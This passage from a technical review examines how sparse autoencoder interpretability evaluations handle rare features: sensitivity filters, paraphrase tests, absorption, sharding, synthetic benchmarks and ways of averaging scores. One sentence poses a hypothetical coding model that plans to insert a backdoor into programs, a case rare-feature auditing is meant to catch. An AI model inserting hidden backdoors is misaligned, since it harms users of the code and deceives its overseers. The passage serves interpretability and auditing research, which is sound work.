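A second filter removed far more features. Many features don't fire on their own examples once the text is cut to 21 tokens, so Tian and colleagues kept only those that still fired on at least 90% of their examples. This cutoff excluded 51% of features in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features. In those with about a million, it excluded 79%, leaving an average of 485 per SAE. Most of these exclusions therefore reflect a dependence on longer context, not rarity. Features that track the topic of a long passage were probably among those excluded.

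The frequency filter is small by comparison, but it selects on what the study measures. Suppose a concept appears on 60 of the 2 million tokens. A feature that fires on all 60 has enough examples to enter the study, but one that fires on only six of them is dropped. Among the rarest features, the filter is most likely to drop those that are rare because they miss cases, which could hide a link between rarity and low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their results are biased towards common features.

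The context filter also raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 in the 112 smaller SAEs from *SAEBench*. Tian and colleagues report that sensitivity falls with width in this collection too, for all seven SAE designs. But after filtering, the averages for every group of SAEs lie between 0.978 and 0.987, so the fall must be small. The evidence from the Gemma Scope SAEs is stronger, because the fall there is larger and persists with other cutoffs.

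### Does rewording silence rare features?

A later study did find a large difference between rare and common features. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts on which a feature fires and checked whether the feature still fired, mainly using TopK SAEs for GPT-2. In an SAE with 12,288 features, of which up to 128 can fire at once, rare features still fired after paraphrasing 58.5% of the time, and common ones 95.6%.

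Part of this gap comes from the measure itself. "Common" features fire on at least half of all inputs, so they would fire on at least half of the paraphrases even if they ignored meaning. "Rare" features fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The volcano feature is 50 times rarer than the lower limit, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues left features below that limit out of their averages because there were too few examples.

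Their comparison among rare features avoids the first problem. They trained SAEs with three widths and three values of $k$, the number of features that TopK allows through. The average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, but barely changed with width.

The TopK cutoff seems to be why a feature can stop firing when a sentence is paraphrased. Only the highest-ranked features fire, and a small change in wording can reverse a close ranking. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th on the original sentence, the lowest rank that still fires, and 155th on a paraphrase with the same content. Among the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

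Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with higher sensitivity for more active features and lower sensitivity in wider SAEs. SAE design probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the seven designs in the *SAEBench* collection include TopK. Unlike Tian and colleagues, Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before passing them to the SAE, although they had trained it to reconstruct single tokens. A paraphrase can also replace the word that a feature tracks, in which case the feature should not fire. It is not yet clear which setting makes rare features more reliable.

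### Absorption: a specific feature silences a general one

A feature sometimes misses its concept because a more specific feature fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that appears to fire on tokens that start with S. It does not fire on "short", although the language model can name the first letter of that word. A separate feature for "short" fires on that token.

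The "short" feature represents the first letter in place of the main feature. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly. Setting it to zero made the model worse at naming the letter. This effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before setting it to zero.

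SAE training rewards this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. Without absorption, two features fire with a value of 1 each, and the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. Now let the direction of the "short" feature include an amount $\delta$ of the "starts with S" direction. The general feature needs to supply only $1-\delta$, and the reconstruction is still perfect. If every feature's direction has length 1, the two values add up to

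$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta=1$, where the general feature does not fire. Chanin and colleagues prove the result for a simpler case without the length limit, where the total is $2-\delta$. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to TopK, where absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. It proposes an extra penalty, calculated over many inputs at once, for dividing a concept between features with similar directions.

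In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues created artificial data in which a general concept appeared on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%. When the two were independent, the SAE found both correctly. But when the specific concept appeared only together with the general one, the general feature did not fire on inputs that contained the specific concept. It fired on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, a sensitivity of 0.8.

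Chanin and colleagues then checked hundreds of language-model SAEs for absorption, using first letters as the test concepts because the correct answer is always known. They found absorption in every SAE, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases in which several features together fire in place of the general feature, or in which the general feature still fires weakly. Karvonen and colleagues later extended the measure to cover both cases.

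The same thing could happen to the volcano feature. If a wider SAE had a separate feature for Vesuvius, the volcano feature might stop firing on that name. All its remaining firings would be on volcanoes, so nobody reading them would think to add "except Vesuvius" to the explanation. This plausibly explains why wide SAEs, which have more of these specific features, have lower sensitivity, but Tian and colleagues didn't measure how much of the drop it accounts for.

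A test that uses ten generated texts can easily overlook a feature's occasional failures to fire. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that misses 5% of the words that start with S. If each text contains one such word, chosen at random, the feature has a 60% chance of a perfect score. Finding these failures requires many more texts, or a list of words with known labels.

### Sharding: one direction divided between contexts

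In absorption, one feature is more specific than the other. Zhang and Wang describe another pattern, called sharding, in which features with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. Each fires rarely because the others cover the other contexts.

The main example comes from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on the article "the", and another fires on possessives such as "their", "whose" and the ending "'s". The two features' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In 192 texts, the article feature fired 316 times and the possessive feature 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

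Zhang and Wang tested whether the two features affect the model in the same way by adding each feature's direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "The committee's primary", where neither feature was firing. Each addition made "aim" more likely as the next word in most of the 18 phrases tested, and the increases were similar in size. This supports the claim that the features write similar information, but the test covers only one target word, which they picked after exploratory trials.

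The sensitivity test would not reveal sharding. Given 15 examples of possessives, GPT-4.1-mini would write more possessives, and the feature would probably fire on them. That is a fair result for a feature described as "possessives", but someone who used it to look for every use of the shared direction would find only 57 of the 366 positions, or 16%.

It is unclear how common sharding is. On average, 21.5% of feature pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 fired at largely separate positions. But so did 80% of pairs in a comparison group with dissimilar decoders, because two rare features seldom fire on the same token anyway. Separate firing is therefore weak evidence of sharding, especially for rare features. Only about 3% to 4% of the pairs with similar decoders both fired at largely separate positions and had different encoders. Even these pairs can't be called shards of one concept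 without a closer look at the contexts in which they fire.

### Firings on unrelated inputs

A feature that fires on every token gets a perfect sensitivity score. The generated texts all resemble the feature's own examples, so the test can't show how often the feature fires on something else. The 15 examples do little to reveal these other firings, because ten of them are the feature's strongest activations, and weak firings may have nothing to do with the concept.

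For a rare feature, an evaluator can fill this gap cheaply by labelling a random sample of its firings, weak ones included. This gives $r$, the share of firings that have the concept. Together with the sensitivity and the firing frequency, it also gives an estimate of how common the concept is:

$$c = \frac{p\,r}{s}$$

Suppose a feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, 90% of its firings fit the concept, and its sensitivity is 0.5. The concept then appears on about 0.018% of tokens, so the concept itself is rare, and missed cases only roughly halve the feature's firing rate. If the sensitivity were 0.01, the concept would appear on 0.9% of tokens, and the feature would be rare almost entirely because it misses cases. This estimate assumes that the feature responds to generated text as it does to ordinary text. It is also very uncertain at low sensitivities, because ten generated texts are too few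 to distinguish a sensitivity of 0.01 from one of 0.1.

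## Tests in which the right concept is known

If every input is correctly labeled for a concept, an evaluator can count how often the concept appears, how often the feature fires, and how often both happen together. From these counts, the evaluator can calculate the feature's sensitivity and the share of its firings that occur on inputs with the concept, without generating texts. The evaluator can also score rare and common concepts separately, so that high scores on common concepts don't hide low scores on rare ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts to compare metrics, and the same approach works for comparing SAEs.

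Researchers get labels for the right concepts either by building artificial data from concepts they chose or by using real data that people have annotated. Artificial labels are exact and can cover thousands of concepts, but the data may lack something that matters in real networks. Human labels describe real data but contain mistakes and cover few rare concepts.

### Artificial data with 16,384 known concepts

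*SynthSAEBench* replaces the language model with a program that generates activations. The program has 16,384 artificial concepts, each with a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. For each example, it randomly selects which concepts are present, gives each one a strength, and adds up their directions. The SAE receives only the sum, but the evaluator also knows which concepts are in it, along with their strengths and directions.

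The program arranges 10,880 of the concepts in trees, where a concept can be present only if its parent is, just as every golden retriever is a dog. This kind of hierarchy led to absorption in the simulation by Chanin and colleagues.

Concept frequencies in the benchmark follow a power law, and an average example contains 34 concepts. The most common concept appears in 40% of examples and the rarest in about 0.05%, which is five times as often as the volcano feature fires. That minimum is realistic for a small SAE. On the curve used to estimate the medians for Gemma Scope, the rarest feature in the SAE with 16,384 features fires on about 0.065% of tokens. But in the SAE with about a million features, roughly 98% of features would fire on less than 0.05% of tokens, making them rarer than any concept in the benchmark.

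The evaluator also has to decide which concept each SAE feature represents. *SynthSAEBench* picks the concept whose direction is most similar to the feature's decoder direction, ignoring the sign. It then scores the feature as a classifier for that concept, so "recall" here is the feature's sensitivity. The benchmark reports the mean of each score over all SAE features.

The main experiments used SAEs with 4,096 features and an L0 between 15 and 45. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. It has to reconstruct its input from small subsets of its features as well as from all of them. Raising L0 increased sensitivity but lowered the share of firings that occurred when the concept was present. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity increased with L0 in Gemma Scope, but they couldn't measure false firings without labels.

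For comparison, *SynthSAEBench* also trained a logistic regression probe on labelled activations for each of the 4,096 most frequent concepts. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain more information about the concepts than the SAE features capture. Part of the gap may exist because each probe used the cutoff that gave the best F1 on validation data, while the SAE features had to use a cutoff of zero.

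The probes also had a mean accuracy of 0.9998 and a mean AUC of 0.9999, even though they missed about 3% of the concepts' appearances and about 2% of their positive predictions were wrong. Because an average example contains 34 concepts, the 4,096 most frequent concepts have a mean frequency of at most 0.83%, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would have a mean accuracy of at least 99.2%.

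### Concepts that no feature represents

*SynthSAEBench* recommends testing SAEs with 4,096 features on its 16,384 concepts, so an SAE can represent at most a quarter of them individually. It recommends this width because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the language model has concepts. But it averages F1 over SAE features, so a concept that no feature represents doesn't affect the score. An SAE that learned the 4,096 most frequent concepts perfectly and none of the others would score 1.

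Measuring how well an SAE recovers rare concepts requires averaging F1 over concepts instead. Each concept gets at most one SAE feature, and a concept without a working feature gets an F1 of zero. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) scores SAEs this way on the same artificial data, using 16,384 features so that every concept could have its own. It also reports "Rare F1", the average over the least frequent quarter of the concepts.

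They chose that quarter using a separate sample of 500,000 examples, so chance variation in the test set couldn't affect which concepts counted as rare. The test set had a million examples, so even a concept with a frequency of 0.05% appears about 500 times, which is enough for a fairly precise F1.

### Why rare concepts take longer to learn

Rare concepts are at a disadvantage during training even if an SAE has room for them. Take a concept that is present with probability $p$ and has the true direction $d^*$. Suppose an SAE feature already fires with a value of 1 exactly when the concept is present, but its direction $d$ is still wrong. If we ignore all other concepts, the average loss and its gradient are

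$$L = \frac{p}{2}\,\lVert d-d^*\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \nabla_d L = p\,(d-d^*)$$

The gradient contains $p$ because examples without the concept contribute nothing to it. With ordinary gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error after time $t$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\eta p t}$$

The time needed to halve the error is proportional to $1/p$, so a concept with a frequency of 0.05% takes 800 times as long as one with a frequency of 40%.

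Most SAEs use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. That size is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, so a factor of $\sqrt{p}$ remains. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with known firings, the slowest direction still takes at least $\sqrt{800}$ (about 28) times as long as the fastest.

An earlier remedy was to change the training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained a general SAE further on text from one subject. For physics, they used a 9,200-token sample to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a large web corpus. If a term is 100 times as common in the selected text as in the whole corpus, its average gradient is also 100 times as large.

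They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, the "tilted" loss is

$$\tilde L = \frac1t \log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

When the setting $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, the expression approaches the largest loss in the batch, so a large loss on a rare concept counts even if it has little effect on the average.

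Muhamed and colleagues counted a token as covered by an SAE if it was among the ten tokens that some feature promoted most strongly in the model's output. The SAE trained on selected physics text covered more of the rare physics tokens than one trained further on the whole corpus. Coverage shows that a feature is related to the token, but not that it activates whenever the token appears. In another experiment, they used SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions from biographies. Replacing the general SAEs with specialised ones raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group it classified least accurately.

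Specialised training requires knowing in advance which subject matters. BeFOND, a method that Vafaii and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the update rule instead. It uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predictions. In the example with one concept, this divides the gradient by $p$, and the error shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$ however often the concept occurs. The proof for many concepts assumes that the firings stay fixed during each update and that the expected firing rates match the actual ones. In real training the firings change as the directions do, so experiments are needed to show whether the method helps.

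### How well SAEs recover rare concepts

BeFOND also has no encoder. It makes repeated small adjustments to work out which features fire, while features with overlapping directions compete to explain the input. The comparison includes two other iterative methods. Matching Pursuit picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. The mean-field method makes repeated adjustments like BeFOND, but learns the directions with Adam.

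The first seven rows of the table are averages over three training runs. The last three rows come from single runs in which Vafaii and colleagues adjusted L0, changed the learning-rate schedule and added ways to keep features from dying.

| Method | F1, all concepts | Rare F1 | Dead features out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
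| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |

All the designs with an encoder did clearly worse on rare concepts in their original form. Much of this seems to come from the training recipe. Almost half of the JumpReLU features were dead, which by itself limits the F1 over all concepts to about 0.51. With the modified recipe, JumpReLU's Rare F1 rose from 0.187 to 0.729. An evaluator who compared only the original versions would greatly overestimate how much the design matters.

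BeFOND still had the best Rare F1 by a wide margin. To test the update rule, Vafaii and colleagues trained one version that found the firings with natural gradients but learned the directions with ordinary ones, and another that used ordinary gradients for both. The full method had a Rare F1 of 0.280 after 1,000 updates, higher than either version had after 100,000. They tuned each version separately, so other settings differed too. On a real language model, BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

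Slow learning can't be the full explanation, because Matching Pursuit and the modified Matryoshka SAE did slightly better on rare concepts than on all concepts together. The artificial data may favour rare concepts, because the program appears to fill its trees with the most common concepts first. If so, the least frequent quarter lies outside the trees, where absorption doesn't arise. In real text, rare concepts often belong to a broader one, as volcanoes belong to mountains, so Rare F1 may make rare concepts look easier than they are.

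Matryoshka's F1 of 0.546 is also compatible with the 0.88 in *SynthSAEBench*, because the SAEs have different widths and only the lower figure counts missing concepts as zeros. Matching Pursuit did poorly among the narrow SAEs, where Matryoshka had the best F1, but was well ahead among the wide SAEs in their original form.

### Bird attributes and lucky matches

For real data, Klotz and colleagues use two datasets of photographs that people have labelled, one for 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape, and the other for 80 kinds of everyday object. They train SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they find the SAE feature with the highest F1.

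A small group of features can also represent one attribute, since an attribute such as "striped belly" can be split between features. The method picks the best feature, sets aside the photographs that feature covers, and looks for another that fits the rest. It stops after three features, or earlier if the next one wouldn't improve F1. The final score is the average over attributes, so a rare attribute counts as much as a common one.

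When we look for the feature that best matches an attribute, a larger SAE has more chances to match it by luck. Suppose an attribute appears in 5 of 1,000 photographs, and each feature fires on 5 photographs at random. A feature that fires on two of the photographs that have the attribute has an F1 of 0.4. The chance that at least one feature does this well is 2.5% with 128 features and 56% with 4,096.

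Luck matters much less for common attributes. If the attribute appears in 500 of the photographs and each feature fires on 500 chosen at random, the best F1 among 128 features is typically about 0.54, and among 4,096 features it is about 0.56.

Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. The untrained score rose steadily with width for both datasets and both image models. Without the correction, wider SAEs would score higher even if they had learned nothing. After the correction, two of the four designs trained on CLIP activations did best on the bird attributes at modest widths, Matryoshka at 256 features and BatchTopK at 512.

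Subtracting the untrained SAE's score can also overcorrect. If a feature truly matches an attribute, with an F1 of 0.9 that owes nothing to luck, its corrected score is still only 0.7 when the untrained SAE reaches 0.2, and 0.5 when a wider untrained SAE reaches 0.4. Another solution is to choose the matching feature on half of the photographs and calculate F1 on the other half, where a lucky match is unlikely to recur. This requires enough examples of the attribute in both halves, which are hard to get for the rarest attributes.

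Klotz and colleagues show one clear failure on a rare attribute, purple underparts. They used an SAE with 256 features, and none of the birds in the four photographs with the highest activations for the matched group had purple underparts. They blame the small number of examples in the training data.

The width of the SAE is another possible cause. In that SAE, 32 of the 256 features fire on each photograph, so the average feature fires on 12.5% of photographs. If an attribute appears in one in 1,000 photographs, it can account for at most 0.8% of the average feature's firings. A single example can't show which explanation is right, and the study doesn't break its scores down by attribute frequency.

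Wrong labels also distort scores more when a concept is rare. Klotz and colleagues found birds whose breasts were visibly striped but not labelled as striped. If a feature fires on exactly the 15 birds with some attribute but the annotators labelled only 10 of them, its F1 is 0.8 instead of 1. Five missing labels would hardly change the score for an attribute with 1,000 examples.

A feature can also match an attribute well by responding to something that often accompanies it. One way to check for this is to use an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping the rest of the picture the same. If the matched features respond to the attribute itself, they should switch on or off. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP activations of the bird photographs, the F1 score kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the score on this test peaked early and then fell sharply. The edited attributes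 were among the most frequent for each part of the bird, so the test doesn't cover rare ones.

### When 5% of the examples are positive

Labelled text can show whether SAE features help to detect a concept when positive examples are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes/no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. To build each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B.

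They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They varied the share of positive training examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and used the same share in the test set. On average, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference at any step. In a separate experiment, they reduced the training set to as few as two examples and again found no average gain.

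A frequency of 5% is high for an SAE feature. It is ten times the mean firing frequency in the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features and 500 times that of the volcano feature. The experiment also used AUC, which doesn't reflect the growing share of false alarms as positives become rarer. The results therefore show that SAE probes don't help with moderate imbalance, but not whether they would help at the frequencies of most SAE features.

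Kantamneni and colleagues wanted similar tests on models whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* has since provided one with artificial data, in which probes also beat SAE features. Vafaii and colleagues ran BeFOND on the same 113 datasets, using a single feature for each. With about 524,000 features, its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE with an encoder trained on the same amount of text. They didn't separate rare concepts from common ones, so the large advantage in Rare F1 hasn't yet been shown on real text.

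The labelled datasets exposed one feature narrower than its explanation. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, and it didn't fire at all on the French translation of "living room".

However, labels for one concept can't show everything a feature responds to. Another feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, while its automatically written explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues consider the explanation wrong, but labels for Italy can't show whether the feature also fires on researchers from other countries. Checking that would require labelling a sample of its firings on ordinary text.

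## From scores for single features to a score for the whole SAE

With artificial data, an evaluator can average an SAE's scores over the known concepts. Nobody has a list of the concepts in ordinary text, so evaluators usually average the scores of a random sample of features. Each feature then counts equally, however often it fires. But someone who looks up the features that fire on a given text will mostly see frequent ones, and the average can be a poor estimate of how clear those are.

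### Averaging over features or over firings

A hypothetical SAE has 1,010 features, of which 1,000 are rare and clear and ten are frequent and unclear. Each token activates one rare feature and three frequent ones.

| | Rare features | Frequent features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 1,000 | 10 |
| Firing frequency of each | 0.1% | 30% |
| Firings per token | 1 | 3 |
| Value when firing | 9 | 1 |
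| Interpretability score | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The uniform average counts every feature once, the frequency-weighted average counts every firing once, and the activation-weighted average also takes the strength of the firings into account:

$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1000\times0.9 + 10\times0.3}{1010} \approx 0.89$$

$$\text{frequency-weighted} = \frac{1\times0.9 + 3\times0.3}{4} = 0.45$$

$$\text{activation-weighted} = \frac{9\times0.9 + 3\times0.3}{12} = 0.75$$

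All three are correct. The expected score is 0.89 for a feature drawn at random and 0.45 for the feature behind a firing drawn at random.

In general, let $s_i$ be the score of feature $i$, $p_i$ its firing frequency and $\bar p$ the mean frequency. The frequency-weighted average is $\sum_i p_i s_i / \sum_i p_i$, and its distance from the uniform average $\bar s$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} - \bar s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,s)}{\bar p} = \mathrm{corr}(p,s)\cdot\sigma_s\cdot\frac{\sigma_p}{\bar p}$$

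where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of the scores and frequencies. The two averages agree if score and frequency are uncorrelated. But the last factor is large when a few features fire far more often than the rest. On the frequency curve used earlier for the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, it is about 6. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation of only −0.1 puts the frequency-weighted average 0.12 below the uniform one.

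Activation weights are comparable only if all feature directions have the same length, because an SAE could otherwise trade larger values for shorter directions.

### The argument for frequency weighting

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the uniform average gives too high a score to SAEs with unclear features that fire often. Removing an unclear feature that fires all the time should improve the score more than removing one that hardly ever fires, but the uniform average gives both removals equal weight.

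They construct an extreme example in which most of the SAE's features each fire on one specific pair of adjacent tokens, which makes them very easy to explain. The few remaining features do all the reconstruction, and there are as many of them as there are numbers in an activation vector. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 numbers, so an SAE with 32,768 features could have 32,000 pair features. If the pair features score 1 and the others score 0, the uniform average is 0.98.

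At most one pair feature fires per token. If each of the other 768 fires on half of all tokens, they produce 384 firings per token, and the frequency-weighted average is below 0.003. You couldn't identify this SAE from its L0 of about 385, because the median for ReLU SAEs in the survey by Zhang and Wang was 354.

Smith and colleagues also compared the two averages on real SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They were testing a new penalty for JumpReLU SAEs. The usual penalty depends only on the mean firing frequency, so an SAE can have a few very frequent features without increasing the penalty if others become rarer. The new penalty adds a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency, and they set it to suppress features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

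Only the frequency-weighted averages showed a clear pattern. On this measure, nearly all SAEs scored lower at higher L0, and SAEs with the new penalty tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs. At high L0, the scores of the SAEs with the new penalty rose again, which the team couldn't explain. In the SAEs the team examined more closely, features that fired more often tended to be less interpretable. The team recommends plotting both the uniform and the frequency-weighted averages.

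They aren't sure that the new penalty is an improvement, though. Frequent features may mean something that nobody has worked out yet, and the penalty may just split a frequent feature into several rarer ones that are equally unclear. Splitting alone can't raise the frequency-weighted average. One feature that fires on 40% of tokens has the same total weight as four that fire on 10% each, so if all of them score 0.3, the average doesn't change. It would rise only if rarer features scored better on the test, which could well happen when the silent examples are random texts.

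The weights also depend on the text used to measure how often features fire. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues used frequencies from chat data, so features that fire often in chats counted for more. The volcano feature would have a much larger weight on geology textbooks than on novels, even if its explanation were equally good for both.

### Do the most active features score worse?

In their survey of more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang sort each SAE's features by their average share of the total activation, instead of by frequency, and divide them into quarters. They then score 20 features from each quarter with their ranking test, in which a judge puts three examples in order of activation strength.

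For features in the most active quarter, 61.8% of the orders were completely right, against 64.1% for the other three quarters. The difference varied with the SAE's design. P-annealing SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty that gradually changes towards a penalty on the number of active features.

| Design | Most active quarter | Difference from the rest, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
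| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| P-annealing | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

The positive differences for JumpReLU and Gated aren't statistically significant. Many of these SAEs also had a very high L0, which spreads the activation over so many features that the quarters may differ little.

The average gap of 2.3 points is small. With 20 questions per feature, it means the most active features scored lower by about half a question each. Even if we gave all the weight to the most active quarter of features, the average SAE's score would fall only from 63.5% to 61.8%. The choice of language model affects the score far more. Among the most active features, the average score was 44.0% for SAEs trained on OPT-125M and 66.5% for one collection trained on GPT-2 small.

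The gap is also too small to measure in one SAE with this procedure. With 400 questions for the most active quarter and 1,200 for the rest, chance variation in the answers alone gives the difference a standard error of about 2.8 points. The result is statistically convincing only because so many SAEs were tested. The most active quarter scored lower in 65.2% of them.

Active features also tend to fire more often, so frequency could have caused the gap. To check this, Zhang and Wang paired features from the most active quarter with others of similar firing frequency in the same SAE. The active features still scored 2.1 points lower (95% interval 1.1 to 3.1), so firing frequency alone doesn't explain the gap. Without pairing, the difference in this analysis was 1.6 points.

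Dividing features into quarters could hide a larger problem among the top few percent, because in the median SAE just 3.3% of the features supply half of the total activation. The gap also depends on which language models write and judge the explanations. On six SAEs, it was 11.3 points when Mistral-7B, a small open model, did both, and 18.8 points when GPT-5.6 Sol did both. But it was only 3 to 4 points when one model wrote the explanations and the other judged them, so the size of the gap with a perfect judge is still unknown.

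Two other checks suggest the result is less general. In SAEs for three larger models, Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, the most active quarter of features scored lower in only 42% to 50% of cases, about what chance would produce. Two SAEs had gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points on the ranking test, but a yes/no test of the same features found no gap. Explanations of very active features may be as good as other explanations at predicting when a feature fires, and worse mainly at predicting how strongly it fires.

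### What weighting leaves out

Both kinds of weighting assume that a feature matters in proportion to its use. This suits someone who wants to understand the features active on an average text, but not someone looking for rare behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding model ever plans to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a program. The features that would reveal this should almost never fire, so all of them could be uninterpretable without visibly changing a frequency-weighted score.

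On the fitted curve, the rarest half of the features in the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features produces about 9% of the firings. If the volcano feature were in that SAE, replacing its correct explanation with a useless one would change the frequency-weighted average by about one millionth. The uniform average would change about 50 times as much, which is still tiny, but it would count each rare feature as much as any other.

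*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature that would barely affect such a score. Counting only activations of at least 60% of its maximum, it fires on 17 of 196,175 amino acids, which makes it about as rare as the volcano feature. Nine of the 17 are histidines in a short motif found in the active site of kinases, a large family of enzymes. The motif is 114 times as common among the histidines the feature fires on as among histidines in general. If features were weighted by these counts, one that fires on 10% of amino acids would get more than 1,000 times as much weight as this one.

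Heavily weighted features can also be artifacts of a particular training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in an SAE from another training run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

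The cause is a few extremely large activations, which concentrate most of the variation in one direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features, and each training run produces a different set. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. They didn't rank features by activation share, but features that rebuild a very large signal often need large values, so activation weighting probably has the same problem. In two Gemma 2 models, however, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred without this step.

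Reconstruction scores are weighted averages as well, and the same direction can dominate them. If it contains a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{total error} = w\times\text{error along it} + (1-w)\times\text{error elsewhere}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 99.9%. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Reporting by frequency band

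An evaluator can report scores separately for each frequency band instead of choosing one set of weights. Each band might cover a factor of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1% of tokens. For each band, the report gives the number of features, their share of all firings and their average score. The table for the invented SAE does this with two bands. A reader can work out both averages from it, and an auditor interested in rare behaviour can ignore the frequent band.

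Evaluators should then sample features within each band, because a random sample of 100 features from an SAE with 16,384 has only a 6% chance of including any of the ten that activate most often. Zhang and Wang exaggerate a similar point when they say that such a sample might contain only one or two features from the most active quarter, since it would contain about 25.

Bands based on fixed frequencies are easier to compare across SAEs than bands based on ranks. By the earlier estimates, the median feature fires about 75 times as often in the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features as in the one with about a million. A result for "features near the middle of the ranking" would therefore cover features that fire at very different rates in the two SAEs.

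A comparison can fail when it covers only one frequency band, as happened in the Boltz-1 study. The study tested whether features that recur across training runs are easier to interpret. The first attempt compared the most and least stable features, matched on firing frequency, and found no difference. Matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band, where almost no feature was clearly interpretable, so a difference had little chance of showing up.

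The researchers then broke the comparison down by frequency, using known biological labels instead of a language-model judge. For each frequency band, they calculated how much more often stable features matched a known concept than all features in that band did.

| Position in the layer's frequency ranking, rarest first | Stable features compared with all features |
|---|---|
| 20th to 60th percentile | 1.72 times as often |
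| 60th to 70th percentile | 1.47 times |
| 70th to 80th percentile | 1.44 times |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 0.97 times |
| 90th to 100th percentile | 1.02 times |

Stability helps in the lower frequency bands but not among the most frequent fifth of features, a difference that a single score for all features would not show. The researchers note that they chose the low-frequency band for their later tests partly because they had seen the effect there, so those results may look better than results from a fresh sample.

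Matching features by frequency still helps separate the effect of frequency from other effects, but it limits the comparison to frequencies found in both groups. Zhang and Wang found partners for about 70% of the features in the most active quarter. Features that fire far more often than any outside that quarter would have been hard to match, so their result provides the least evidence about the most frequent features.

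### How exclusions change an average

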